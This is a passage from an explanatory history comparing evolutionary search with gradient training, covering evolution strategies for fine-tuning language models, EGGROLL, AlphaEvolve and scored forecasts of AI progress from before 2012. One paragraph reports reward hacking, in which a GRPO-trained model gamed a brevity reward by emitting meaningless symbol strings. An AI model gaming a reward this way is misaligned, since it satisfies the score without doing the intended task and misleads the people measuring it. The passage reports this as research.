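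Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber, including Clune, then tried an even simpler genetic algorithm, which only mutated the best networks, without crossover or averaging. The networks had more than four million weights. On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, OpenAI's evolution strategy and a gradient method called DQN each had the best score in three, and A3C, another gradient method, was best in four. By their count, the genetic algorithm used about a fifth of DQN's computation. But random search also beat DQN in three of the games, which suggests that some of them were easier than researchers had assumed. On the walking humanoid, which needs finer control, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and still did slightly worse.

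Another team at Uber tested evolution strategies on handwritten digits, where the true gradient was available for comparison. Their network had about three million weights, and with a large enough population the strategy came close to the accuracy of gradient descent. With 10,000 perturbations, the estimated gradient for a network this size has a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with the true one. That was enough to learn digits, but the strategy needed thousands of trials to roughly approximate a gradient that one backward pass computes.

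Gradient methods still lead in reinforcement learning for large networks. In the two years after its paper on evolution strategies, OpenAI used PPO, a gradient method, to train a network of about 159 million parameters that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Evolution remains a good choice when the network is small, the simulator needs little computation, processors are plentiful and rewards are rare. The 2017 experiments showed that evolution could train networks with millions of weights, but not that it could replace gradient methods where the gradient was easy to compute.

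### Thirty random copies of a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned whole language models of up to eight billion parameters with a population of only 30, although models of that size had seemed an even less promising subject. In each round, their program added a little random noise to every parameter of 30 copies of the model and scored the copies' answers. To save memory, it stored only the seed for each set of noise and changed the model one layer at a time.

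The main test was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For example, given the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, the model can answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Only the final answer earns a reward. The experiments compared evolution with PPO and GRPO, the gradient-based reinforcement learning methods that developers most often use for language models. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better-than-average ones more likely.

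| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO, better of two settings | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
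| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Every method scored the same total number of answers, and evolution did not need backward passes. Evolution usually matched the accuracy of the gradient methods with less than a fifth of the scored answers. Qiu and colleagues tuned the gradient methods' settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run, so the comparison seemed to favor the gradient methods.

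In a second test, a model with seven billion parameters was rewarded for brief answers. Training with GRPO sometimes led to reward hacking, in which the model produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a penalty was added for drifting from the original model's behaviour. The evolution strategy used no such penalty, and no reward hacking occurred in these runs. At nearly the same reward, its answers drifted about half as far from the original model's as GRPO's did, by a standard measure. Its results also varied much less from run to run.

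It is surprising that 30 trials were enough. For seven billion parameters, the formula for random perturbations gives a cosine of about 0.00007 with the true gradient. Almost all of each step was therefore at right angles to the gradient, which should have ruined the model if movement in those directions mattered for the task. Qiu and colleagues suggested that language models may have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that only a few directions matter much, and that random noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward. They had no direct evidence for either explanation. They said earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for much smaller networks, though Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in OpenAI's 2017 work at 1,440.

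### EGGROLL and a million perturbations

Evolution strategies run inefficiently on graphics chips, because the chips are fast when many inputs share the same weights and each candidate in an evolution strategy has its own. In November 2025, Sarkar and colleagues introduced EGGROLL, an evolution strategy that makes simpler random changes to the weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an ordinary evolution strategy draws a random number for each of about 16.8 million weights. EGGROLL can draw one number for each input and one for each output, or 8,192 numbers, and change each weight by the product of its two numbers.

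All the candidates can then share the large multiplication by the original weights, and each needs only a correction that takes little computation. For models with a billion parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times as fast, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it. Each change is simple, but the final update adds up many of them and can alter the weights in complicated ways.

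Sarkar and colleagues used the extra speed to train a language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. The network had six layers, stored all its weights as 8-bit whole numbers and had no smooth functions for backpropagation to differentiate. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and the largest reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on new text, where lower is better. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation on equally large batches of text, reached 3.58.

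The evolved network won narrowly, and its largest population needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. That ratio probably understates the difference in arithmetic, because backpropagation's batch of 16 sequences leaves most of a graphics chip idle. The evolved network made at least a million forward passes per step, while backpropagation needed 16 forward passes and 16 backward ones. The transformer also learned by plain gradient descent, although developers nearly always train transformers with Adam, a variant that works much better on them. Neither result was good by modern standards, since GPT-2 reached about one bit per byte on ordinary text in 2019.

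Training from scratch may have needed such a large population because a few random perturbations give a poor estimate of the gradient. A transformer of these dimensions has about five million weights. For a network of that size, an estimate from two perturbations has a cosine of about 0.0006 with the gradient, and an estimate from a million has a cosine of about 0.4, if the formula roughly holds for EGGROLL's simpler perturbations.

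Gradients still work far better than evolution for training from scratch on a differentiable loss. Evolution might become useful for training from scratch if developers had spare computation and very little data, or if they wanted to build networks from non-differentiable parts. EGGROLL is the best evidence so far that such networks can learn language, but it does not weaken the case for gradients in the networks people use now.

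EGGROLL did better at fine-tuning. Sarkar and colleagues worked mostly with RWKV-7, a recurrent model that needs little memory for each answer it generates. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO in the same time on the same graphics chip. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on that chip, while GRPO could generate only 64. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter version's score from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, after 12 hours on 32 chips. GRPO needed too much memory to train that model. On Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers, the two methods did about equally well. Evolution's advantage therefore came largely from how it used memory and hardware, and it depended on the model's design.

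### A replication, and what the model forgot

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated part of Qiu and colleagues' work with the same evolution program but a different version of GRPO. They trained two models on Countdown and on three sets of mathematics problems, with 200 examples from each. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were no more than about four percentage points, but GRPO led by 22 points on Countdown with the Llama model.

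| Countdown accuracy | Qiu and colleagues: evolution | Qiu and colleagues: best GRPO | Abdi and colleagues: evolution | Abdi and colleagues: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The two studies' evolution results for the Llama model nearly agree, but in the later study GRPO did more than twice as well with Llama and nearly four times as well with Qwen. Abdi and colleagues reported each run's peak accuracy, which may explain some of the difference. They also mention the GRPO software, its settings and the testing method as possible causes. Whatever the cause, evolution's large lead in Qiu and colleagues' study does not look like a general property of the two methods. Yao described similar disputes in 1999, in which the result depended on which version of the rival method a researcher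 had chosen.

Abdi and colleagues also tested whether the model kept its earlier abilities while it learned Countdown. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. With evolution, Countdown accuracy improved little after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed roughly level.

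They traced the loss to the size and spread of the changes. After 500 rounds, evolution had moved the model's weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left roughly 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution altered nearly all of them. One would expect this from such a small population. With 30 perturbations and 1.5 billion parameters, the sideways part of a step is about 7,000 times as long as the useful part. Some of the sideways movement cancels over many rounds, but the rest accumulates. It may not harm performance on Countdown, where the reward depends on only a few directions, but may still damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

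This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that evolution changed a model's answers less than GRPO did. But they measured the change on test questions like those the model had trained on, and weights can move a long way without affecting one narrow set of answers. The evidence for forgetting is also limited, because it comes from one model, one new task, one old ability and one population size. A larger population would reduce the random movement of the weights.

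*Neural Thickets*, another 2026 paper, suggests why random changes to a trained model can improve it. Yulu Gan, who had worked on the evolution study with Qiu, and Phillip Isola found that larger and better-pretrained models have more good solutions close to their trained weights. They made randomly changed copies of a model in a single round, kept the copies that did best on a task, and had them vote on each answer. With large, well-trained models, this was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. In small models, useful changes were too rare for random sampling to find.

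Gradient-based reinforcement learning is still the leading way to fine-tune language models for reasoning, though evolution is now a serious alternative when memory is limited. Many people had assumed that random search over billions of parameters was hopeless, and the results weaken that version of the claim that gradients won. But every one of these experiments began with a model that gradient descent had pretrained on a very large amount of text, and if good solutions are common near such a model, the pretraining is the reason.

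### Searching over network designs and programs

Kitano's hope that evolution could design networks came closer to success. A design has no slope for gradient descent to follow, because a network either has an extra layer or does not. In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google compared three ways of searching for image-recognition designs: evolution, a gradient-trained network that proposed designs, and random choice. Each method used the same hardware and tried about 20,000 designs, and gradient descent still trained each one's weights. Evolution found good designs sooner than the gradient-trained network and reached a similar or slightly higher accuracy. Both beat random choice. Evolution's best design, AmoebaNet, matched or exceeded the best human designs on ImageNet.

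The main obstacle to evolving programs had always been that random mutations nearly always break working code. Language models removed much of that obstacle, because a model trained on a great deal of code can suggest sensible changes. Google DeepMind used language models this way in FunSearch in 2023 and extended the method in AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025.

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system keeps a database of programs it has tried. It prompts Google's Gemini models to improve on some of the good ones, given their scores. It then runs and scores the new program, and adds it to the database if it is promising. The language model does part of the job that Turing had given to an intelligent experimenter.

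AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and faster code for training Gemini that cut the training time by about 1%. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

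The developers also tested what each part contributed. The results were worse when they removed the evolutionary database and repeatedly asked the models to improve the same starting program, and also when only a small language model proposed the changes. So evolution and gradient training both improved the results, in different ways.

Others soon built on the same approach. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, from September 2025, aimed to get similar results from far fewer trials. It found a record arrangement of circles in a square after about 150 trials. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, evolved the code of a programming assistant and raised its score on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50%. This system is close to what Clune proposed in 2019.

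Evolution is strongest in systems that improve programs against a numerical score, where it often supplies the outer loop. This success is not evidence against gradient training, because the quality of the mutations depends on a gradient-trained model, which Koza's genetic programming did not have. Gradients may also take over more of the search. In January 2026, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues described TTT-Discover, which stores earlier attempts much as AlphaEvolve does, but also keeps training the language model on the single problem it is trying to solve. It beat several of the best results from evolutionary systems with fixed models.

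## What researchers and forecasters predicted before 2012

Comparisons of evolutionary search and gradient-based training before 2012 were small, and researchers could interpret them in different ways. We can score what they wrote at the time on whether it got the direction, method and date right, and keep their later recollections separate.

### Hinton's claims from 1986 to 2006

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, but they did not forecast that it would produce intelligent machines. They ended their paper by suggesting that researchers look for ways a brain could do gradient descent. In his 1989 review, Hinton was just as cautious about hard tasks such as speech recognition.

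Much more boldly, Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote in *Science* in 2006 that it had been obvious since the 1980s that backpropagation would work very well in deep autoencoders, networks that compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. It needed only fast enough computers, big enough datasets and starting weights close enough to a good solution, and they thought all three conditions now held. They had the right method and roughly the right conditions six years before AlexNet. But their claim about the 1980s is a recollection, and it is hard to reconcile with Hinton's complaint in 1989 that backpropagation converged too slowly.

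Hinton also expected deep networks to need a first stage of learning without labels, and he titled one of his 2006 papers *To recognize shapes, first learn to generate images*. AlexNet later learned to recognise images without that stage.

### Bengio and LeCun's case against shallow methods

Bengio and LeCun (2007) made a much fuller case for deep networks in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, a chapter in a book about kernel machines. Kernel machines were the leading rival to deep networks, and most of the chapter's arguments were against them.

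They argued that a kernel machine is little more than a template matcher. They called this design shallow because training on the right answers adjusts only the weight given to each match. In a deep network, training adjusts every layer, so later layers can build on what earlier ones detect.

Templates work poorly when characters vary. A capital U often shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with another U a few pixels further along. A program that compares pixels may therefore need a separate template for each combination of position, slant and style, and every new kind of variation multiplies the number of templates.

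Shallow designs can also need far more parts than deep ones. In the worst case, a circuit with two layers of logic has to store the answer for a large share of all possible inputs. With 32 binary inputs there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and the largest memory chip of 2006 could hold about that many answers. To add two numbers, engineers instead build a circuit that works digit by digit and carries, so its size grows only in proportion to the number of digits. Bengio and LeCun cited a proof that a machine with the popular Gaussian kernel, which uses training examples as templates, needs at least 2^(*d*−1) templates for the parity task with *d* inputs. With 20 inputs that is 524,288 templates, while a chain of 19 exclusive-or units does the same job.

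A deep network can represent a compact solution to a problem, but training may not find it. For example, gradient descent usually fails to learn parity when there are many inputs.

Bengio and LeCun's experiments were better evidence that training works. The images showed 50 toys from five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals, from many angles and under different lighting. The programs trained on images of 25 of the toys and had to classify images of the other 25. In a harder version, the toys varied in position and size and appeared against cluttered backgrounds.

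| Method | Error, plain background | Error, cluttered background | Training time, cluttered set (minutes at 1 GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on raw pixels | 11.6% | 43.3% | 10,944 |
| Convolutional network | 6.0% | 7.2% | 5,880 |
| The same kind of network with a support vector machine as its last stage | 5.9% | 5.9% | about 330 more |

Clutter almost quadrupled the support vector machine's errors but barely affected the network's. The network also trained faster and had already reached a 7.5% error rate after 2,100 minutes.

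Bengio and LeCun gave the support vector machine raw pixels instead of the hand-designed features that vision researchers normally used, which may have made it a weak baseline. They did this on purpose, because they wanted to know how much human work each method requires and thought that nobody could design separate features for the thousands of tasks an intelligent machine must do. Their result supports that argument, but it did not show that networks could beat the best hand-designed systems on ordinary photographs. Such hand-designed systems won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011.

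### What they forecast

Bengio and LeCun called deep architectures "a promising avenue" for scaling machine learning towards AI. Their requirements for a suitable algorithm included many layers, millions of parameters, efficient training on very large datasets and the ability to use unlabelled data. They also hoped that a system trained on a large variety of tasks would learn a new one from a few labelled examples, much as large language models later did. They gave no timeline, saying only that research on deep architectures was in its infancy and that better algorithms remained to be discovered.

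LeCun was blunter in his slides from the same period. In August 2006, he wrote that backpropagation could train deep architectures "reasonably well", and better if they had some built-in structure, as convolutional networks do (LeCun, 2006). In December 2007, he summed up a workshop on deep learning by predicting that deep hierarchical systems would ultimately be used for complex tasks such as vision, speech and language (LeCun, 2007). This came true for speech and vision within about five years, and later for language. He also answered the standard objection that theorems show a shallow kernel method can learn anything. He pointed out that such theorems don't limit how large the shallow machine must be.

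These specialists were less reliable about how to train the networks. In a July talk, LeCun (2007) said that training "Deep Belief Networks", the type that Hinton trained one layer at a time, was a necessary step towards vision that copes with changes in viewpoint. He may have meant deep networks in general, in which case he was right. But Bengio and LeCun also thought layer-by-layer pretraining held great promise for overcoming the difficulty of training deep networks, and AlexNet won without it.

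Their own evidence that pretraining helped convolutional networks was thin. On the standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, with distorted copies added to the training set, pretraining the first layer cut the error from 0.49% to 0.39%, a difference of ten digits. Simard's simpler network had reached 0.40% in 2003 without pretraining. The evidence was stronger for fully connected networks, where pretraining had brought the error on undistorted digits below 1%, compared with about 1.5% without it.

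Bengio and LeCun cited no work on evolutionary algorithms. They were arguing for deep networks over kernel methods, which had most of the field's attention, and apparently saw no need to justify using gradients instead of evolutionary search.

### The wider field and two bets

Outside this small group, neural networks had gone out of fashion. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recalled in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, the field's main meeting, had pointed out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Papers with "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" or "variational methods" in the title were more likely to be accepted.

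Simard and colleagues gave no figures for the correlation, which could have several causes. Reviewers may have disliked the topic, or the stronger researchers may have already left it. Either way, an ambitious student who looked at the programme would have concluded that it was better to work on something else.

Simard and colleagues thought researchers were wrong to neglect neural networks. They argued that researchers had avoided them because training seemed to require "arcane black magic", and that some of the tricks had only been necessary on slow computers. They believed that convolutional networks would do best on visual tasks in general, because these networks make use of which pixels are next to each other. They correctly forecast the method, and for a good reason, nine years before 2012. Platt, one of the coauthors, was best known for a fast way to train support vector machines,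 a competing method, so he had no obvious motive to promote neural networks.

On 14 March 1995, two researchers at Bell Labs put the disagreement in writing. Larry Jackel, who headed the group LeCun worked in, and Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, made two bets, each for a fancy dinner, with LeCun as witness.

Jackel and Vapnik made two bets. In the first, Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would have a quantitative explanation, with clear conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks worked on large databases. Vapnik bet that they would not, and he would still win if he found the explanation himself. In the second, Vapnik bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995. Hinton (2012), in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, showed the document to students and judged that each man had lost the bet he proposed.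 He said the obstacle had been that computers and datasets were too small, not a lack of theory.

Jackel lost the first bet because the limits that theorists had proved by 2000 were too loose to explain why large networks did well. Vapnik lost the second because banks were still using convolutional networks to read cheques, and other companies were using them to recognise handwriting on tablet computers and to find faces. But Jackel needed only some sensible people to be using neural networks in 2005 to win the second bet. Predicting that most of AI would use them would have been a much stronger claim.

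The bets are most useful as evidence that expertise did little to settle the question. Vapnik and Jackel worked in the same laboratory, with the same digit data and some of the best programs of each kind, yet each expected his own side to do well.

### The Netflix entry as a picture of good practice

The Netflix contest shows what capable engineers did when they cared about results rather than any particular method. Robert Bell, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky at AT&T won the first yearly prize, in 2007, with a blend of 107 models, on which they reported spending more than 2,000 hours. Their predictions had a typical error of 0.8712 stars, compared with 0.9514 for Netflix's own system.

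Netflix later looked at which parts were worth using. Matrix factorisation alone had an error of 0.8914 and the restricted Boltzmann machines alone 0.8990, while a simple mixture of the two reached about 0.88. These two models, one of them a small neural network, therefore gave about nine-tenths of the improvement. The other 105 took more work but added only about a tenth. An observer in 2007 would have needed arguments like Bengio and LeCun's about what happens with more data and richer inputs to see the neural network as the part that would grow.

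### Legg's forecasts

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, published unusually precise predictions on his blog. In his December 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. The average of his distribution was 2028, and he put a 90% chance on it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He had been naming 2025 for about ten years.

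He started from hardware, as Moravec had. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020, and it did so in 2022. At that speed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about three years, so his view that computing power would soon stop being the main obstacle looks reasonable in hindsight. He also noticed that graphics cards trained deep belief networks up to a hundred times as fast as ordinary processors.

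Legg was partly right about which methods would work. He thought the brain's reward system worked much like a known form of reinforcement learning, and that the hard part was to match the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He guessed that within ten years "deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation models, slow feature analysis etc." would produce something good enough. His list includes deep belief networks, but also three techniques that never became important. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg also gave that autumn on MC-AIXI, a general game-playing algorithm that is not a neural network. It could play noughts and crosses and a simple Pac-Man and was learning draughts, with chess to follow.

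In *The Teenies*, a set of predictions for the 2010s that he amended in January 2010, Legg expected more groups to start working on general AI from 2015, with serious funding. OpenAI started in December 2015, and several others followed. Legg was already looking for money to start his own project, so he could help bring this about. He also first predicted that the market for graphics cards would collapse because they would become better than consumers needed. After criticism, he decided that this probably wouldn't happen within ten years. Graphics cards became the main equipment for deep learning.

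In a comment under the post, a reader suggested that machine translation and face recognition would have a strong impact in the coming decade. Legg guessed that they would improve but remain limited to situations where errors didn't matter much, because removing the last few per cent of errors might require something close to general AI. By 2017 neural networks were translating web pages for hundreds of millions of people, and phones had face recognition for unlocking. Legg, one of the most optimistic forecasters, had underestimated how far deep learning would get on narrow tasks before it became general.

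At the end of 2011 Legg left his predicted dates unchanged and added that within eight years he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By 2019 separate networks could do each of these things. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm, but could not process audio.

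Legg's main date, 2025, is harder to score because he also predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it did. A dispute over whether it arrived in 2025 would therefore not by itself prove him wrong. He puts the chance of an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do at 50% by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His estimate has hardly changed since his original prediction, but it has not yet been confirmed.

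In a comment on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman reasonably objected that people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience had very different expectations, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90% confident in an 18-year window. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that this sample probably had a selection bias.

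### The surveys of experts

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in 2009, as described in Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists eleven academics, including six doctoral students, as well as people from companies and research organisations and one patent attorney. All but four of the respondents were doing AI research. The respondents were probably more optimistic than the rest of the field, because they had chosen to attend a meeting about building general AI.

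Most of the survey's questions were about when machines would pass the Turing test, match a third grader, do work worthy of a Nobel Prize and surpass human beings. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Elhefnawy, 2010) reports that 15 of the 21 respondents expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, while a significant share answered "never" to some questions, especially the one on superhuman intelligence. Other questions covered technical approaches, including neural networks and evolutionary learning. A majority preferred a design that combined several approaches to one centred on a single technique.

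Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger poll. They asked 549 people and got 170 answers, from participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the field's hundred most-cited authors. The first group answered in November 2012 and the last in May 2013. This was within eight months after AlexNet's win, when many people outside computer vision had probably not heard of it.

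In one question, respondents chose the approaches they thought might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. They could choose as many as they liked, and on average they chose between four and five.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
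| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Embodied systems | 35% |
| Methods nobody yet knows | 33% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |

Neural networks were ahead of evolution, but not by much. Three-fifths of the experts did not choose neural networks, even though they could tick more than one box. Faster hardware and large datasets, the two things Hinton thought networks had lacked, were each nearly as popular as neural networks, but the published totals do not show whether the same people chose all three. If the field believed this just after AlexNet, an outsider who deferred to expert opinion before AlexNet would have had only a slight reason to favour gradient-trained networks over evolution.

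### The scores

| Forecast | Cheaper route than evolution | Gradient-trained networks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 1989 | yes, by implication | hoped for, not predicted | none |
| Vapnik, 1995 | yes, by implication | wrong, expected their end | wrong, by 2005 |
| Jackel, 1995 | yes, by implication | right that people would keep using them | wrong on theory, by 2000 |
| Simard and colleagues, 2003 | not discussed | right for images | none |
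| Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006 | yes, by implication | right, but with pretraining | conditions already met |
| Bengio and LeCun, and LeCun's slides, 2006–2007 | yes, by implication | right, but with pretraining | none |
| Legg, 2009 | yes | one of several candidates | 2025–2028, still open |
| AGI-09 survey, 2009 | yes, by implication | most preferred a mixture | Turing test by the 2040s |
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–2013 | yes, for most | 40% ticked them | even chance by 2040 |

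Good's 1965 article would get credit for predicting neural networks but not the use of gradients. Moravec and Kurzweil would get credit for hardware but not for method, and Yudkowsky's 2008 posts would get none for networks or for a date. Nearly everyone gets credit for direction, because they were working on something that needed far less computation than rerunning evolution. Only people who worked on neural networks, or had tested them on images, did well on method, and none of them gave a date.

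### Later recollections

Hinton's and LeCun's recollections don't suggest that the rise of deep learning was obvious even to them, though they helped bring it about. Hinton told his students in 2012 that he, Rumelhart and Williams had invented backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, found it didn't work very well and dropped it. He came back to it in 1985. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* records that LeCun stopped working on neural networks between 1996 and 2002, during what he called a "black period", and worked on image compression instead. These recollections are easier to trust because they don't flatter either man.

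Other memories explain why outsiders stayed away from neural networks. Communications of the ACM quotes Hinton's recollection that people thought he was "just completely crazy" to work on them in the 1970s. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces an interview in which Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, describes hearing Hinton speak at Berkeley. Norvig and other students built a network that learned exclusive-or. They then ran it on a real problem overnight and for another day, but it failed, so they went back to knowledge-based systems. Norvig thought the talk was in 1981, but Hinton had just abandoned backpropagation then and had not yet published it, so either the date is wrong or the students were using a different method.

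In the same interview, Norvig's host recalled that around 2003 the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller told him the best systems for reading handwriting were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. This memory is third-hand and two decades old. If it is accurate, Koller knew the relevant result and drew the opposite conclusion to LeCun's, which would have been a reasonable judgement about one task.

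Hinton's explanation of the delay has changed too. In the 2012 lecture he said computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He later said computers had been millions of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. The larger numbers fit the jump from LeCun's 1989 network to AlexNet better, but even in 2012 he seems not to have fully realised how much computation had been missing.

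### Forgotten prophets and hedged bets

Historians go back and read the people who turned out to be right, so the record favours them. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, founded Numenta to build a layered learning system modelled on the cortex, and in late 2010 the company's followers expected commercial uses very soon. Itamar Arel was developing a competing system called DeSTIN, which people also described as deep learning, and Ben Goertzel wanted to use it for the perception of a childlike robot. All three believed in layers of learned features and took their inspiration from the brain. If one of their systems had succeeded, people would now be quoting Hawkins's 2004 book as the great prediction, but none did, so few accounts of deep learning mention them.

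Forecasters who name several methods are also more likely to be right by chance. Someone who lists five of ten equally likely candidates has a 50% chance of including the winner without knowing anything about them. Legg's list and the answers to Müller and Bostrom's poll should therefore count for less than LeCun's commitment to one approach, even though backing several is often sensible.

Researchers rarely make clear bets, which would help show what they expected. *Betting on Bets* reports that Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker had run a magazine column on scientific bets for three years, and that almost all AI researchers approved of the idea but almost none offered a bet. The bets between Jackel and Vapnik are famous partly because there are so few others to cite.

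Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions of when AI will arrive from plans, which say that a particular approach will succeed if somebody carries it out. Bengio and LeCun's chapter is mostly a plan. A plan can look good for decades because its supporters can always say that nobody has carried it out properly yet. In 2007, supporters of evolutionary search could say this about as fairly as supporters of deep learning could. Judging between the two approaches therefore requires looking at the evidence each side offered.

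### Knowledge and commitment

In 1989, specialists' confidence in neural networks came mostly from their commitment to the approach. They had a sound argument that using gradients took less computation than random trials, and they had a network that could read postal digits, but nothing showed that large networks would beat other approaches to AI.

By 2007, advocates of deep networks had a reason to expect kernel methods to fail on varied images, and a test in which a kernel method made about six times as many errors as a deep network. Simard and colleagues, whose team included a specialist in support-vector machines, had reached a similar view. LeCun had left the subject for six years and then returned, so he was probably not guided by loyalty alone. A neutral reader of this work could reasonably have thought that deep networks would more likely than not take over image recognition, given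 enough labelled pictures.

Deep learning researchers were more confident about the rest of AI than their evidence justified. Bengio's group had shown in 2003 that a neural network could predict the next word in a text better than the standard method of counting short phrases, but that was a long way from understanding language. They had almost no evidence for reasoning and planning. They expected deep networks to help there because of their hypothesis that all these tasks shared a common structure that a layered system could learn. Vapnik, who was as talented and had a better theory, believed just as sincerely in a different hypothesis.
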